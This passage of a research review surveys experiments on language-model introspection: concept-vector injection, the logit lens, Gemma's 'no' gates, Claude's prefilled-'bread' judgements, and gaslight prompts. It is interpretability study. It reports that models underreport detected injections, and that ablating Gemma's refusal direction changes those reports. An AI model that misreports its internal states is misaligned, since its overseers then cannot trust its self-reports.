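It is less clear that the document worked by informing the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues called it accurate information about introspection in their ICML abstract, but in a later version of the paper they say only that it argues introspection is possible. They tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background text, and the results varied greatly. When the background text was a poetic passage about salience, the model answered "yes" 47% of the time without an injection, and the injection made "yes" less likely.

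The same document had different effects on other models. With it, Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on injection trials and control trials) of 88.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, mainly because it answered yes on 97% of control trials when given the document.

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen than its denials suggested. At around layer 48, "yes" began to gain probability on injection trials. The gap between injection and control trials was widest at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% under injection. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. This pattern appeared across prompts, so a researcher who looked only at sampled answers could miss the effect.

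Lederman and Mahowald also saw late suppression in their larger Qwen and Llama models. On trials where the model coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials. Later layers brought it back down. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no. Because steering was still active at the point they measured, their readings don't show that a signal persists after steering stops.

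The logit lens applies the network's final scoring step to vectors that the remaining layers have yet to revise, so a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 may be a crude first guess that later layers correct. It does not show that the model had decided to say yes and then held back. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the suppression but tested none of them. Training on human feedback may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, such claims may have been rare in the original training text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

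### Is the signal only a push toward "yes"?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 34 other questions to check for a general bias toward "yes". With the accurate description of the experiment, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers.

As with Lindsey's checks, a large push toward "yes" could go unnoticed on questions the model answers with near certainty. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the model normally gave "yes" a one in 100,000 chance on a factual question, the same push would raise it only to about 0.08%, which is within the observed range.

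The probability of "yes" did shift for less certain answers, by up to 8 points on matters of opinion or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people and models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several prompts, the questions often answered wrongly shifted more than the detection question, but with the document on introspection, the detection question shifted most, by 39.1 points.

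*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares scores instead of probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, at eight layers and five steering strengths. Injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by about the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese (average difference −0.006 ± 0.033). In that model, a shift toward "yes" on the detection question is therefore not evidence of detection, even though it occurs before the model writes any text.

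The size of the disturbance is a poor explanation for the result in Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reran 16 of the prompts with random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors. The random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Vectors of the same length may not disrupt the model equally, but the gap is very wide.

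A task without yes-or-no answers provides better evidence. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave models a prompt containing ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of the ten positions or at none, and asked the model to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They took whichever permitted answer had the highest score before the model wrote anything. Their averages over six kinds of labels were as follows:

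| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. A bias against "none" might make a model name a position, but would not lead it to the right one. When the researchers injected random vectors of equal length, accuracy was below chance. The models also rarely picked a position when the researchers put the concept word itself there and injected nothing, so a visible trace did not produce the effect.

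These percentages are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The labels also affected the results. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of control trials.

Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found only a general shift toward answering "yes". The two results are compatible because a model's activations can contain usable information about where an injection took place even if its yes-or-no answers show only a bias.

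### Which of nine concepts?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could tell which concept they had injected. After removing the vector, they showed the model a numbered list of nine concepts, including cats, love, truth and programming, along with the option of no injection. They shuffled the list five times and read the probabilities the model assigned to the digits.

To summarise the results, they used mutual information, which measures how much a prediction depends on the concept behind it:

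I = H(prediction) − H(prediction | injected concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what the model will predict, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the injected concept. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, and telling nine concepts apart perfectly takes log2(9), or about 3.17 bits.

Mutual information rose from 0.61 bits without the document on introspection to 1.05 bits with it (the ICML abstract gives the first figure as 0.62). The higher value is about a third of the maximum and is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely candidates to about 4.3, compared with 5.9 for the lower value.

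The measure does not require correct predictions, so a model that always swapped "truth" and "fear" would lose no information. With the document, the correct concept received about 30% of the probability on average, compared with 11% for guessing. Most of this came from programming, at 99.7%, and truth, at 95.6%, but many of the wrong predictions were also for these two concepts. Cats and bread each received less than 0.5% when injected.

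The figures come from layer 62 and exclude the "no injection" option, so they describe information inside the network rather than answers the model would have given. Much of that information had disappeared from the readings by the final layer, as it had for "yes".

Random disturbance could not produce this pattern, but Lederman and Mahowald object that steering could produce it without any recognition. The injected concept may remain prominent in the stored keys and values, which would make the model more likely to choose it from a list.

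Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that the model had to produce a digit from a freshly shuffled list, so an inclination to say "love" would not by itself favour the digit 3. This rules out a direct push toward the concept word as the explanation, though such a push can complete "the injected thought is about" while steering is active. But a lingering representation of love could still draw the model's attention to the matching item on the list, and the model would then copy the number beside it. The researchers accept that their test doesn't exclude this.

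Some of the paper's results suggest that a model can carry information about the concept without detecting the injection. Mutual information was highest, at 1.66 bits, with a prompt that asked poetically whether any concept was "echoing", but detection with that prompt was at chance. Across all 24 prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did tend to carry more information about the concept on prompts where it was more sensitive to injections, with a correlation of 0.68. The two larger models showed no significant correlation.

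Researchers could test the objection by showing the model the same list and asking it to pick any item. If the model picked the injected concept as often as before, the original result would show only that the concept was still prominent. If it picked the concept more often when asked about injection, that would suggest that the question itself made a difference.

### How an injection disables Gemma's default "no"

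*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B leads the model to claim that it has detected an injection. The researchers used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a layer's calculation and break it into many recurring patterns, called features. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and measured the features at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply began.

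Some features in Gemma's later layers, which the researchers call gates, favour answering "no". The most influential one also responds to ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic "no", as in "Heck no". When nothing is injected, the gates are active and Gemma denies detecting a thought. An injection activates many features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just above it. These suppress the gates, which makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes".

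To test this account, the researchers restored features to their normal levels in some injection trials. In some trials without an injection, they set the features to the levels an injection would have produced.

| Features changed | Detection with injection, after restoring normal levels | Detection without injection, after copying injected levels |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
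| About 441,000 evidence carriers | fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| 200 features that most favour "yes" | little change | close to zero |

The first row is the most relevant to written cues, because Gemma has written none of its reply at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the gates there eliminated about three quarters of the detections, so most of them depended on something that happened before the reply began. The rest could involve other features. They could also involve clues in the text, because another model graded the complete replies. The last row is also evidence against explaining the detections as a simple push toward "yes", because the features that most favoured that answer made hardly any difference.

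Attention seems to play different roles in the two circuit studies. No single attention head was critical to detection in Gemma 3 27B. In the task with ten positions, Zou and colleagues found one or two heads in each model that strongly influenced which position the model named. When they redirected those heads toward a different position, the model named that position more often than any other. These heads appear to supply information about the injection's position, which a model needs to locate an injection but not to detect one.

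Gemma's base version did not distinguish injection trials from control trials. It claimed an injection on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. Gate suppression was also much weaker. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, first distinguished the two kinds of trial reliably after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The assistant version of Gemma may detect more than it reports. The researchers removed its refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. At a steering strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates responded to injections as before. The model may underreport because training it to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states.

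Removing the refusal direction also made Gemma's replies less coherent at higher strengths, so clues in the text might have contributed to the increase. A follow-up makes this unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers repeated the comparison on five models, including Gemma, and estimated detection from the scores of "yes" and "no" instead of from written replies. Removing the refusal direction increased the gap between detections and false positives in all five, by between 15 and 58 percentage points at the best setting for each. Removing a random direction usually did not have this effect.

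### Why an early signal need not be knowledge of an injection

A signal measured before the model samples any text cannot be an inference from the model's own output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had also already removed the steering vector, so it could not have directly affected the answer.

Probability matching remains a possible explanation. Qwen read the first message while the vector was active, so the stored keys and values could preserve a trace of ordinary text having been unexpected. Lederman and Mahowald's stray-word experiment counts against this explanation for their models, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test it.

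Singh and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism that would pass every test of timing. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds some threshold. It could detect injections reliably without using any text, but nothing in it would represent an alteration as such. They compare what this program lacks to a feature of some programming languages that lets a program get descriptions of its own values, rather than only calculate with them. Suppressing a default "no" might be a more elaborate version of the threshold. In their experiments, models also reported odd prompts as injected thoughts.

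When the researchers set the gates to the activity they have under injection, but injected nothing, Gemma still reported an injected thought on up to a quarter of trials. Quieting the gates is therefore enough to produce some of these reports, whatever the cause. This doesn't settle whether Gemma's correct reports express knowledge. Stimulating a person's visual system can also make them report a flash that isn't there, and people still see real flashes.

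Qwen's activations distinguished the injection trials from the controls, but when it answered "yes," it was agreeing with whichever explanation the prompt supplied. In one version of the prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely said they had finetuned the model toward a concept, and asked whether it detected finetuning. With the document on introspection, balanced accuracy was 84% for this false description and 70% for a truthful description of the injection.

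In an exploratory experiment, the researchers had a version of Qwen that finetuning had made broadly misaligned process the first exchange. They then passed its stored keys and values to the original model, which answered the question. This raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question by only 0.8 points on average, but by 11.9 points on ambiguous questions such as whether a calzone is a pizza.

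## Claude judges whether a word placed in its reply was its own

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided clues in the reply by measuring Qwen's answer before Qwen had written anything. Lindsey instead placed an obviously unrelated word in Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Lindsey kept the word the same in every condition and varied only what happened to Claude's activations.

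### "Bread" as a response to a crooked painting

The experimenter shows Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asks what word Claude thinks about when reading it. The experimenter then fills in Claude's answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". The user's next message is "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically says it didn't mean to say the word.

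Claude does not need an inner sense to do this. Anyone reading the conversation could guess that the word was a mistake, because a crooked painting has nothing to do with bread and the user's question is a clue that something has gone wrong. The LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms* points out that a model can also criticise a sentence that a user wrote, so judging a line of text to be misguided does not require introspection.

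"It was an accident" is not quite right either, because Claude did not choose the word, and Lindsey's question doesn't include that option. The answer therefore can't show whether the model thinks it made a slip or thinks someone else wrote the word. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more exact question, telling the model that someone may have inserted text into its earlier replies and asking whether it generated all of them itself.

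Models are not very reliable at disowning inserted text, even without an injection. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put the same question to ten open models. When an inserted opening had changed their behaviour, the models claimed on average that 25.3% of the resulting replies were intended. Africa, Souly and colleagues, in *Prefill awareness*, found that the ability to notice a tampered conversation was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared in normal conversation.

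### Adding "bread" to the earlier activations

In the key condition, Lindsey injects the vector for "bread" while Claude processes the sentence about the painting, ending the injection before the prefilled word. Claude then claims more often that it meant to say "bread". It also makes up a reason for having thought of the word. In one published example, the reason is so strange that Claude retracts its claim, while in another the reason is plausible and Claude stands by it.

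The full experiment used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, with injections at a range of layers and at strengths from 1 to 16. Replies were at most 20 tokens long, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded them. The experiment measured the apology rate, which is the share of replies in which Claude disowns the word. A reply in which Claude claims the word and then takes that back does not count as an apology.

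In Opus 4.1, the matching vector lowered the apology rate only within a limited range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. The paper gives the rates for each model only in charts.

The comparison between models uses each model's best combination of layer and strength, which again favours lucky results. Suppose injection had no effect on a model that apologises 80% of the time. If the experimenter tried five strengths at each of ten layers, with 50 trials per combination, the lowest of the 50 measured apology rates would typically be about 67%. Small reductions in the weaker models' apology rates could therefore be luck. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing because the effect extended over a range of layers.

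The text before Claude's answer is identical with and without the injection, so the altered activations must have contributed to the difference in the answers. They could not have done so by making Claude write a word that revealed the injection, because the experimenter had written or fixed all the text before the answer. The injection had also ended by then, so it could only have influenced the answer through the stored keys and values.

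Claude still had to read the word "bread" to judge it, but the experiment shows that its judgement also depended on something that was not in the text.

### Four reasons Claude might accept the word

Lindsey ran two controls to narrow down what that something was. One injected the vector for an unrelated word into the sentence. The other injected the matching vector after the prefilled word, while Claude processed the user's question. Four possible explanations make different predictions about whether these controls should lower the apology rate:

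| Why Claude accepts "bread" | Unrelated vector, before the word | Matching vector, after the word |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes less certain of any answer | Yes | Yes |
| It is inclined to talk about bread | No | Yes |
| Bread seems to fit the sentence | No | No |
| It has a stored plan to say "bread" | No | No |

The first explanation comes from *Introspection or entropy?*, which found that injections often weaken confident answers in open models. Claude is normally confident that "bread" was a mistake, so any injection might make it less confident. But Lindsey measured each model's reduction from the lower of two baselines, one with no injection and one with the vector for an unrelated concept injected. The reported reductions are therefore larger than any the unrelated concept caused.

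The second explanation is that the vector makes Claude more likely to mention bread, and claiming the word lets it do so. If so, injecting the vector during the question should work at least as well, since that is closer to the answer. In Opus 4.1, it had no similar effect. This makes the explanation unlikely, although an injection at that point might also disturb how Claude reads the question.

Neither control counts against the third explanation. If the experimenter had openly changed the sentence to "The painting of a loaf hung crookedly on the wall," any reader, including Claude, would have had a good reason to accept "bread". The injection may do the same invisibly by making Claude's representation of the sentence partly about bread. An unrelated vector would not make "bread" fit, and a vector injected during the question would come too late to change how Claude had read the sentence.

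Lindsey found that Claude could still copy the sentence at intermediate strengths in some layers, so the vector had not overwritten it. But copying a sentence and judging what it is about may draw on different information. The paper suggests that attention heads in early layers may retrieve the exact words while heads in later layers retrieve more abstract content. If so, Claude could copy the sentence about the painting perfectly and still treat it as related to bread.

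Lindsey favours the fourth explanation, that Claude computes what it is about to say before answering and later checks the word in its reply against that stored plan. Claude could mistake the injected vector for such a plan because the vector came from the moment before Claude would answer "Tell me about bread", but it may equally represent a topic the user had raised.

### How an attention head could make the comparison

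Lindsey suggests that the check could be the work of "concordance heads", attention heads that respond when two things match. The current token produces a vector called a query, and the head compares it with the key stored at each earlier token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight given to an earlier token is:

weight = exp(q · k)

Here q is the query, k is the key, and q · k is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The head divides each weight by the total to get shares of attention. Suppose the word "bread" produces a query of (0, 2), and a token in the sentence has a key of (1, 0). Then q · k is 0 and the weight is 1. If the injection changes the key to (1, 1.5), q · k becomes 3 and the weight rises to about 20. The head then attends strongly to that token, and later layers could use this as evidence that the reply was intended.

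A head of this kind would give the same result whether the key represented a planned answer or the subject of the sentence, so finding one would show how Claude makes the comparison but not what it compares the word with.

### Claude can disown a word it was inclined to say

The layers where injection worked in the prefill experiment fit poorly with the idea of a stored plan. Lindsey had used the same opening prompt in an earlier test that let Claude name whatever word it thought of. In that test, injections about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 worked best, so injecting "bread" at that layer makes Claude more likely to answer "bread" itself. Yet in the prefill experiment, Claude still disowned the word after injections at that layer.

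The check may take place between the middle layers and the two-thirds point, where it would miss anything injected later. It could still work in ordinary use, because plans that arise normally develop through the earlier layers too. But because of the mismatch, whether Claude accepts a word does not directly measure whether Claude had been about to say it.

The experimenter wrote "bread" in every condition, so when Claude says it meant to say the word, its answer is true at most in the sense that it would have said it anyway. An experimenter could measure how likely that was by letting Claude answer freely many times under each injection. If Claude were reporting its own inclination, it should accept a prefilled word more often when it would have been more likely to choose that word itself.

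### Swapping Llama's stored record of the question

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an exact repeat of the bread experiment on an open model. Lederman and Mahowald placed stray words in Qwen's and Llama's replies, but asked about injected thoughts rather than intentions. In the closest counterpart, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B. Lindsey also worked on the bread experiment, so this is not a fully independent check.

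The researchers told Llama to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. One question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." They began the answer with "Haggis is" and let Llama continue.

Haggis is a good answer, unlike "bread" after a sentence about a painting, so an outsider who saw only the text would have little reason to suspect that it was prefilled. Llama still gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subject areas, which the researchers chose because short prefills reliably triggered detection there.

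This may reflect Llama's knowledge of its own habits. When the researchers sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, Llama's choices of topic were much more concentrated than those of its base version. A fresh copy of Llama could therefore predict which food it would normally pick and recognize that haggis was a different choice, without any record of what the original run had planned.

G. and Lindsey then left the text unchanged and replaced the keys and values stored for the question with those from a run in which the user had written "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

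The opposite swap produced false alarms. Llama first chose its own topic and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the researchers swapped in the record of a question about a different topic, Llama disowned that answer. This happened in all eight areas for at least one timing of the swap, but in only five when the swap started at the first generated token.

A loss of certainty cannot explain these results, since it would not take a probability past 0.5.

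The timing of the swap also counts against probability matching. The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama assessed it. By then Llama had already processed "Haggis is" as a reply to the original question, so the stored activations would have reflected any surprise, but the verdict followed the new record instead.

G. and Lindsey tested this further by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts. The first lay along the directions in Llama's activations they had found to track surprise and uncertainty about the next word, and the second was everything else. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the second reproduced the full effect. However, surprise could also be represented along directions they did not identify.

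The swap does not show whether the stored record holds Llama's plan or the user's request. The researchers read the record as Llama's intention to discuss a topic, but the replacement came from a question that named haggis. Anyone shown that question would expect an answer about haggis, not pizza. Llama may have compared its answer with what it now represented as the user's request, much as Claude may have accepted "bread" because the sentence seemed to be about bread.

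### Telling a plan from a fitting word

Vectors from two new kinds of prompt could help test whether Claude consults its plans. In the first, the user asks a riddle whose answer is bread without using the word, and the experimenter records the activations just before the reply. In the second, the user talks about bread but tells Claude to reply "violin". Both sets of activations should represent bread as a topic, but only the first should represent a plan to say it. If only the first kind of vector made Claude accept a prefilled "bread" as its own, that would be good evidence that it consults its plans.

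Even then, Claude might not be treating the plan as its own. *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues that because models learn mostly by predicting what other people wrote, they have no reason to link their internal states with authorship. A model also predicts what other speakers will say and could check their words against those predictions in the same way. To test this, an experimenter could have a second person in the transcript answer "bread" to the sentence about the painting, then ask Claude whether that person meant to say it. If the injection made Claude say yes as often as it does for its own replies, its answers would depend on how expected the word was, regardless of who said it.

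## Odd prompts that models report as injected thoughts

When a model answers before writing anything, it can't have inferred the injection from its own output. But it may be detecting only that its current state is unusual, not that someone altered its activations. In most of the experiments so far, researchers either injected a concept or did nothing, so both descriptions were true on injection trials and false on control trials. A model that detected only the unusual state could therefore answer every question about injections correctly. Singh and colleagues tried to separate the two by using text alone to put models in an unusual state.

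### A prompt about an obsession with olives

In a new kind of trial, which the researchers call "gaslight", they leave the activations alone but begin the prompt with about 20 statements such as "You are obsessed with olives" and "Nothing matters except olives." The usual explanation of the injection experiment follows. They ran 500 gaslight trials for each of 32 concepts, including olives, Zurich and vagueness.

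On injection trials, they added the concept vector while the model read the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For each combination of layer and strength, they ran 500 of these trials spread across the concepts, then reran the best combinations with more trials.

The model had to begin its answer with a number that stood for one of the options. The researchers stopped steering before the model wrote anything, except in Gemma-3-27B, where steering the prompt alone had no effect. Gemma still had to give the number first, so no model could draw on its own earlier output. Only gaslight trials had a visible trace, and it was in the prompt.

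### Gemma reports odd prompts more often than injections

In the first version, the prompt mentioned only two possibilities: the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which could both tell injection trials from control trials in this version, often labelled gaslight trials as injections. Three other models gave the answer "injection" at these rates:

| Model | Control trials | Gaslight trials | Injection trials |
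|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

Gemma reported an injection on almost half of the gaslight trials but on about one in nine real injection trials. Llama-3.1-8B reported one about equally often on both kinds of trial. Qwen2.5-72B almost always answered that nothing had happened, so its low rate on gaslight trials does not show that it could tell those trials from real injections.

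Gemma's errors may involve the circuit described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which an injection suppresses features that normally make the model more likely to answer "no". The most influential of these also responds to ordinary text, so an odd prompt might suppress it too. Researchers could test this by measuring these features on gaslight trials.

The choice of answers may also have encouraged the errors. A researcher who writes that a model cannot stop thinking about olives has, in an everyday sense, put a thought about olives into it, and neither available answer describes that well.

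### Llama misses a manipulation in plain view

In the second version, the prompt said that the researcher would inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third, and do nothing on the rest. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama's answers to a more conversational wording of this prompt show where it went wrong:

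| Actual trial | "Control" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity, not to changes in their activations.

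The gaslight results fit this conclusion less well. Llama reported some kind of interference on 78% of injection trials, 45% of gaslight trials and 34% of control trials. If it was responding to irregularity in general, the gaslight prompt was apparently not very irregular for it.

Llama also missed evidence in the prompt itself. A prompt such as "You are obsessed with olives" is plainly meant to make the model talk about olives, yet Llama answered "prompt manipulation" on only 28% of gaslight trials, compared with 22% of control trials. With the same wording, Qwen2.5-72B labelled every gaslight trial as a control. The models could have avoided these errors without access to their internal states, because the answer was in the text. The errors suggest that the models were bad at sorting trials into the three categories, which could also have hidden a real ability to sense injections.

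A perfect score would also have been ambiguous. A model could get one by answering "prompt manipulation" whenever the prompt contained the obsession statements, "injection" whenever something seemed wrong without them, and "control" otherwise. This would require only reading the prompt and vaguely detecting an irregularity. Singh and colleagues accept that success on their test would not establish introspection in the strong sense they have in mind.

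### How similar are the two states?

The gaslight prompt and the injection may also produce similar activations. To make the vector for olives, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the word "olives" in a request to say something about olives, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The vector therefore captures part of how reading about olives changes the model's activations.

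The choice of layer may have increased the similarity. With the main wording, Llama-3.1-70B gave its best results when the researchers injected the vector at layer 2 of 80, so almost the whole network processed the altered activations much as it would a change in the words. Lindsey got the best results from Claude by injecting about two thirds of the way through the network, where an injection might be easier to distinguish from text.

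If the two states are similar enough, even a model with perfect access to its current state could not tell which procedure produced it. Someone can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is an ear infection or a new medicine. The confusion between gaslight and injection trials is good evidence that these models did not reliably identify the cause, but much weaker evidence that they sensed nothing.

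The results also depended on wording. Qwen3-32B distinguished injection trials from control trials when the prompt was a plain instruction, but not when the researchers presented the same task as a conversation. The two Llama models made the distinction with both wordings. Whenever a model could make this simpler distinction, it still failed to reliably distinguish injection trials from gaslight trials.

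### An injection that raises "yes" for every question

A model might also say "yes" without sensing even an irregularity. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, a revised version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection in Llama-3.1-8B is only a general shift toward answering "yes".

The researchers injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt, such as "The door opens slowly," and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before it wrote anything. They tested ten concepts with ten sentences each, at eight layers and five strengths.

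Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 below "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by an average of 3.19. Hahami and colleagues counted any rise above the model's usual score as detection, which gave 97.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But "yes" still scored about 0.77 below "no". If those are the only two answers, "yes" has a 32% chance, so the model would usually have denied the injection.

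The same injection raised "yes" by 3.22 when the researchers asked factual questions like Lindsey's. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found nearly the same match in this model. The high adjusted accuracy is therefore not evidence of detection.

### Which sentence has the stronger injection?

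Hahami and colleagues used a test whose answers were numbers, so a general shift toward "yes" could not help. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They supplied the beginning of the answer and compared the model's scores for "1" and "2". Then they swapped the strengths, so a preference for either sentence would help on one trial and hurt on the other.

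For injections at layer 3, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. Guessing would give 50%. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%.

In another test, the researchers showed the model ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They repeated this for each sentence in turn, so the text was the same wherever the injection was. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model scored as follows:

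| Injected layer | Steering strength | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |

These results are among the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each is based on at least 500 predictions, so luck cannot explain them. A few concepts were much easier to locate than average. For example, the model located "origami" correctly every time when it was injected at the first layer with a strength of 2. Average accuracy was at or below chance from layer 11 upward.

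The model had written nothing and the text did not reveal the injected sentence, so the altered activations must have guided the choice. But the researchers told the model that one of the sentences contained an injected thought, and began its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought." The task therefore shows that the model can find an injection it has been told about, but not that it would notice one unprompted. Zou and colleagues gave the same model a task with ten positions and the option to answer "none", and it named the correct position on 44% of injection trials.

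### Attention to whatever stands out

Hahami and colleagues examined the network's attention to see how the model found the sentence. They used five sentences, injected a concept at layer 2, and compared attention from the prompt's last token with and without the injection. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the affected sentence. A researcher can easily find this change by comparing the two runs, but the model has no injection-free run to compare with its own.

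The answer itself took longer to form. Under the logit lens, the correct number ranked first on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A later injection leaves fewer layers for this process, and the network also reduces the effect of the injected vector as it continues computing.

Hahami and colleagues call the ability "partial introspection" but suggest it uses the same general-purpose mechanisms as ordinary text processing. If so, attention might go to whatever stands out, whether the cause is an injected vector or a strange sentence. This would fit the confusion Singh and colleagues found.

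Oddness alone cannot fully explain these reports, because the models in Zou and colleagues' task rarely chose a position where the researchers had openly placed the concept word. A single out-of-place word may be too small a disturbance, or an altered vector may stand out in a way that a word does not. To compare odd text with injection directly, an experimenter could put an absurd sentence among nine plain ones, inject a concept into one of the plain ones, and ask the model which sentence contains the injected thought.

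### Does an injection just make a model less certain?

*Introspection or entropy?* instead attributes such shifts to a loss of certainty, which would weaken a confident "yes" as well as a confident "no". The "entropy" in the title is the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions.

The author's main comparison covered seven depths and five strengths. On average, the detection question moved toward "yes" only 0.013 further than factual questions did (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163), but the difference was +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B.

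The author found that the model's confidence before the injection predicted much of the movement. In its simplest form, the explanation says:

change in the gap = −k · g

Here g is the gap without an injection, measured as the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and k is the fraction of that gap that the injection removes. In the flat Earth example, the injection halves both gaps, so the detection score rises by 1.5 (from −3 to −1.5) and the factual score rises by 4 (from −8 to −4).

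In the example, the detection question moves 2.5 less than the factual one even though the model has detected nothing, so a real detection signal worth 2.5 would produce no difference between the two. If the models were usually more certain about the facts than about the injection, an average difference near zero in the main comparison does not rule out detection. A fairer test would use the factual questions to predict how far a question with a given starting gap should move, then check whether the detection question moved further.

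### What a loss of certainty leaves unexplained

A loss of certainty could explain some of the answers that Singh and colleagues collected. With three options, it should bring each answer's share closer to one third. Llama-3.1-8B's answers shifted slightly in that direction in the conversational version. The model answered "control" on 43% of control trials and 40% of injection trials, while each of the other two answers rose from about 28% to 30%.

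For Llama-3.1-70B, an injection reduced the share of "control" answers from 66% to 22%. If the injection had only made the model less certain, the share would have fallen no lower than about a third. Something else must have made the model less likely to call the trial normal, although it did little to help the model choose between the two kinds of interference.

A loss of certainty also cannot explain how Llama-3.1-8B picked the right sentence out of ten, since it would only spread the answers more evenly. It does not fit all of the model's yes-or-no scores either. When Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at layer 8 or later, the gap between "no" and "yes" on the detection question grew slightly instead of shrinking.

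The steering schedule may account for some of this. Hahami and colleagues steered only the tokens of one sentence, while *Introspection or entropy?* left steering on as the model answered. A researcher from the Pearson-Vogel study criticised that choice in the comments, arguing that steering adds a good deal of noise unrelated to the concept and that switching it off before the answer removes much of the uncertainty.

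The author acknowledges other limits. The experiments measured uncertainty only between "yes" and "no", so they do not show that the injection made the model's other predictions less certain. The cause of the shrinking gap is also unknown. A loss of certainty does not predict all the results with reversed questions, where Mistral-123B became more inclined to say "yes" to the facts and Gemma-1B moved toward "yes" on both kinds of question. The author claims only that this method of testing open models for introspection is badly confounded, not that the models cannot introspect.

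### Sensing an irregularity and knowing its cause

A model that says "Something unusual is happening in my processing" is right on an injection trial and arguably right on a gaslight trial too. Singh and colleagues say that if a model really represented its processing as abnormal, that representation should respond to several kinds of abnormality. By this standard, a model that reacts to both trials is wrong only if it adds, on the gaslight trial, that someone has altered its activations.

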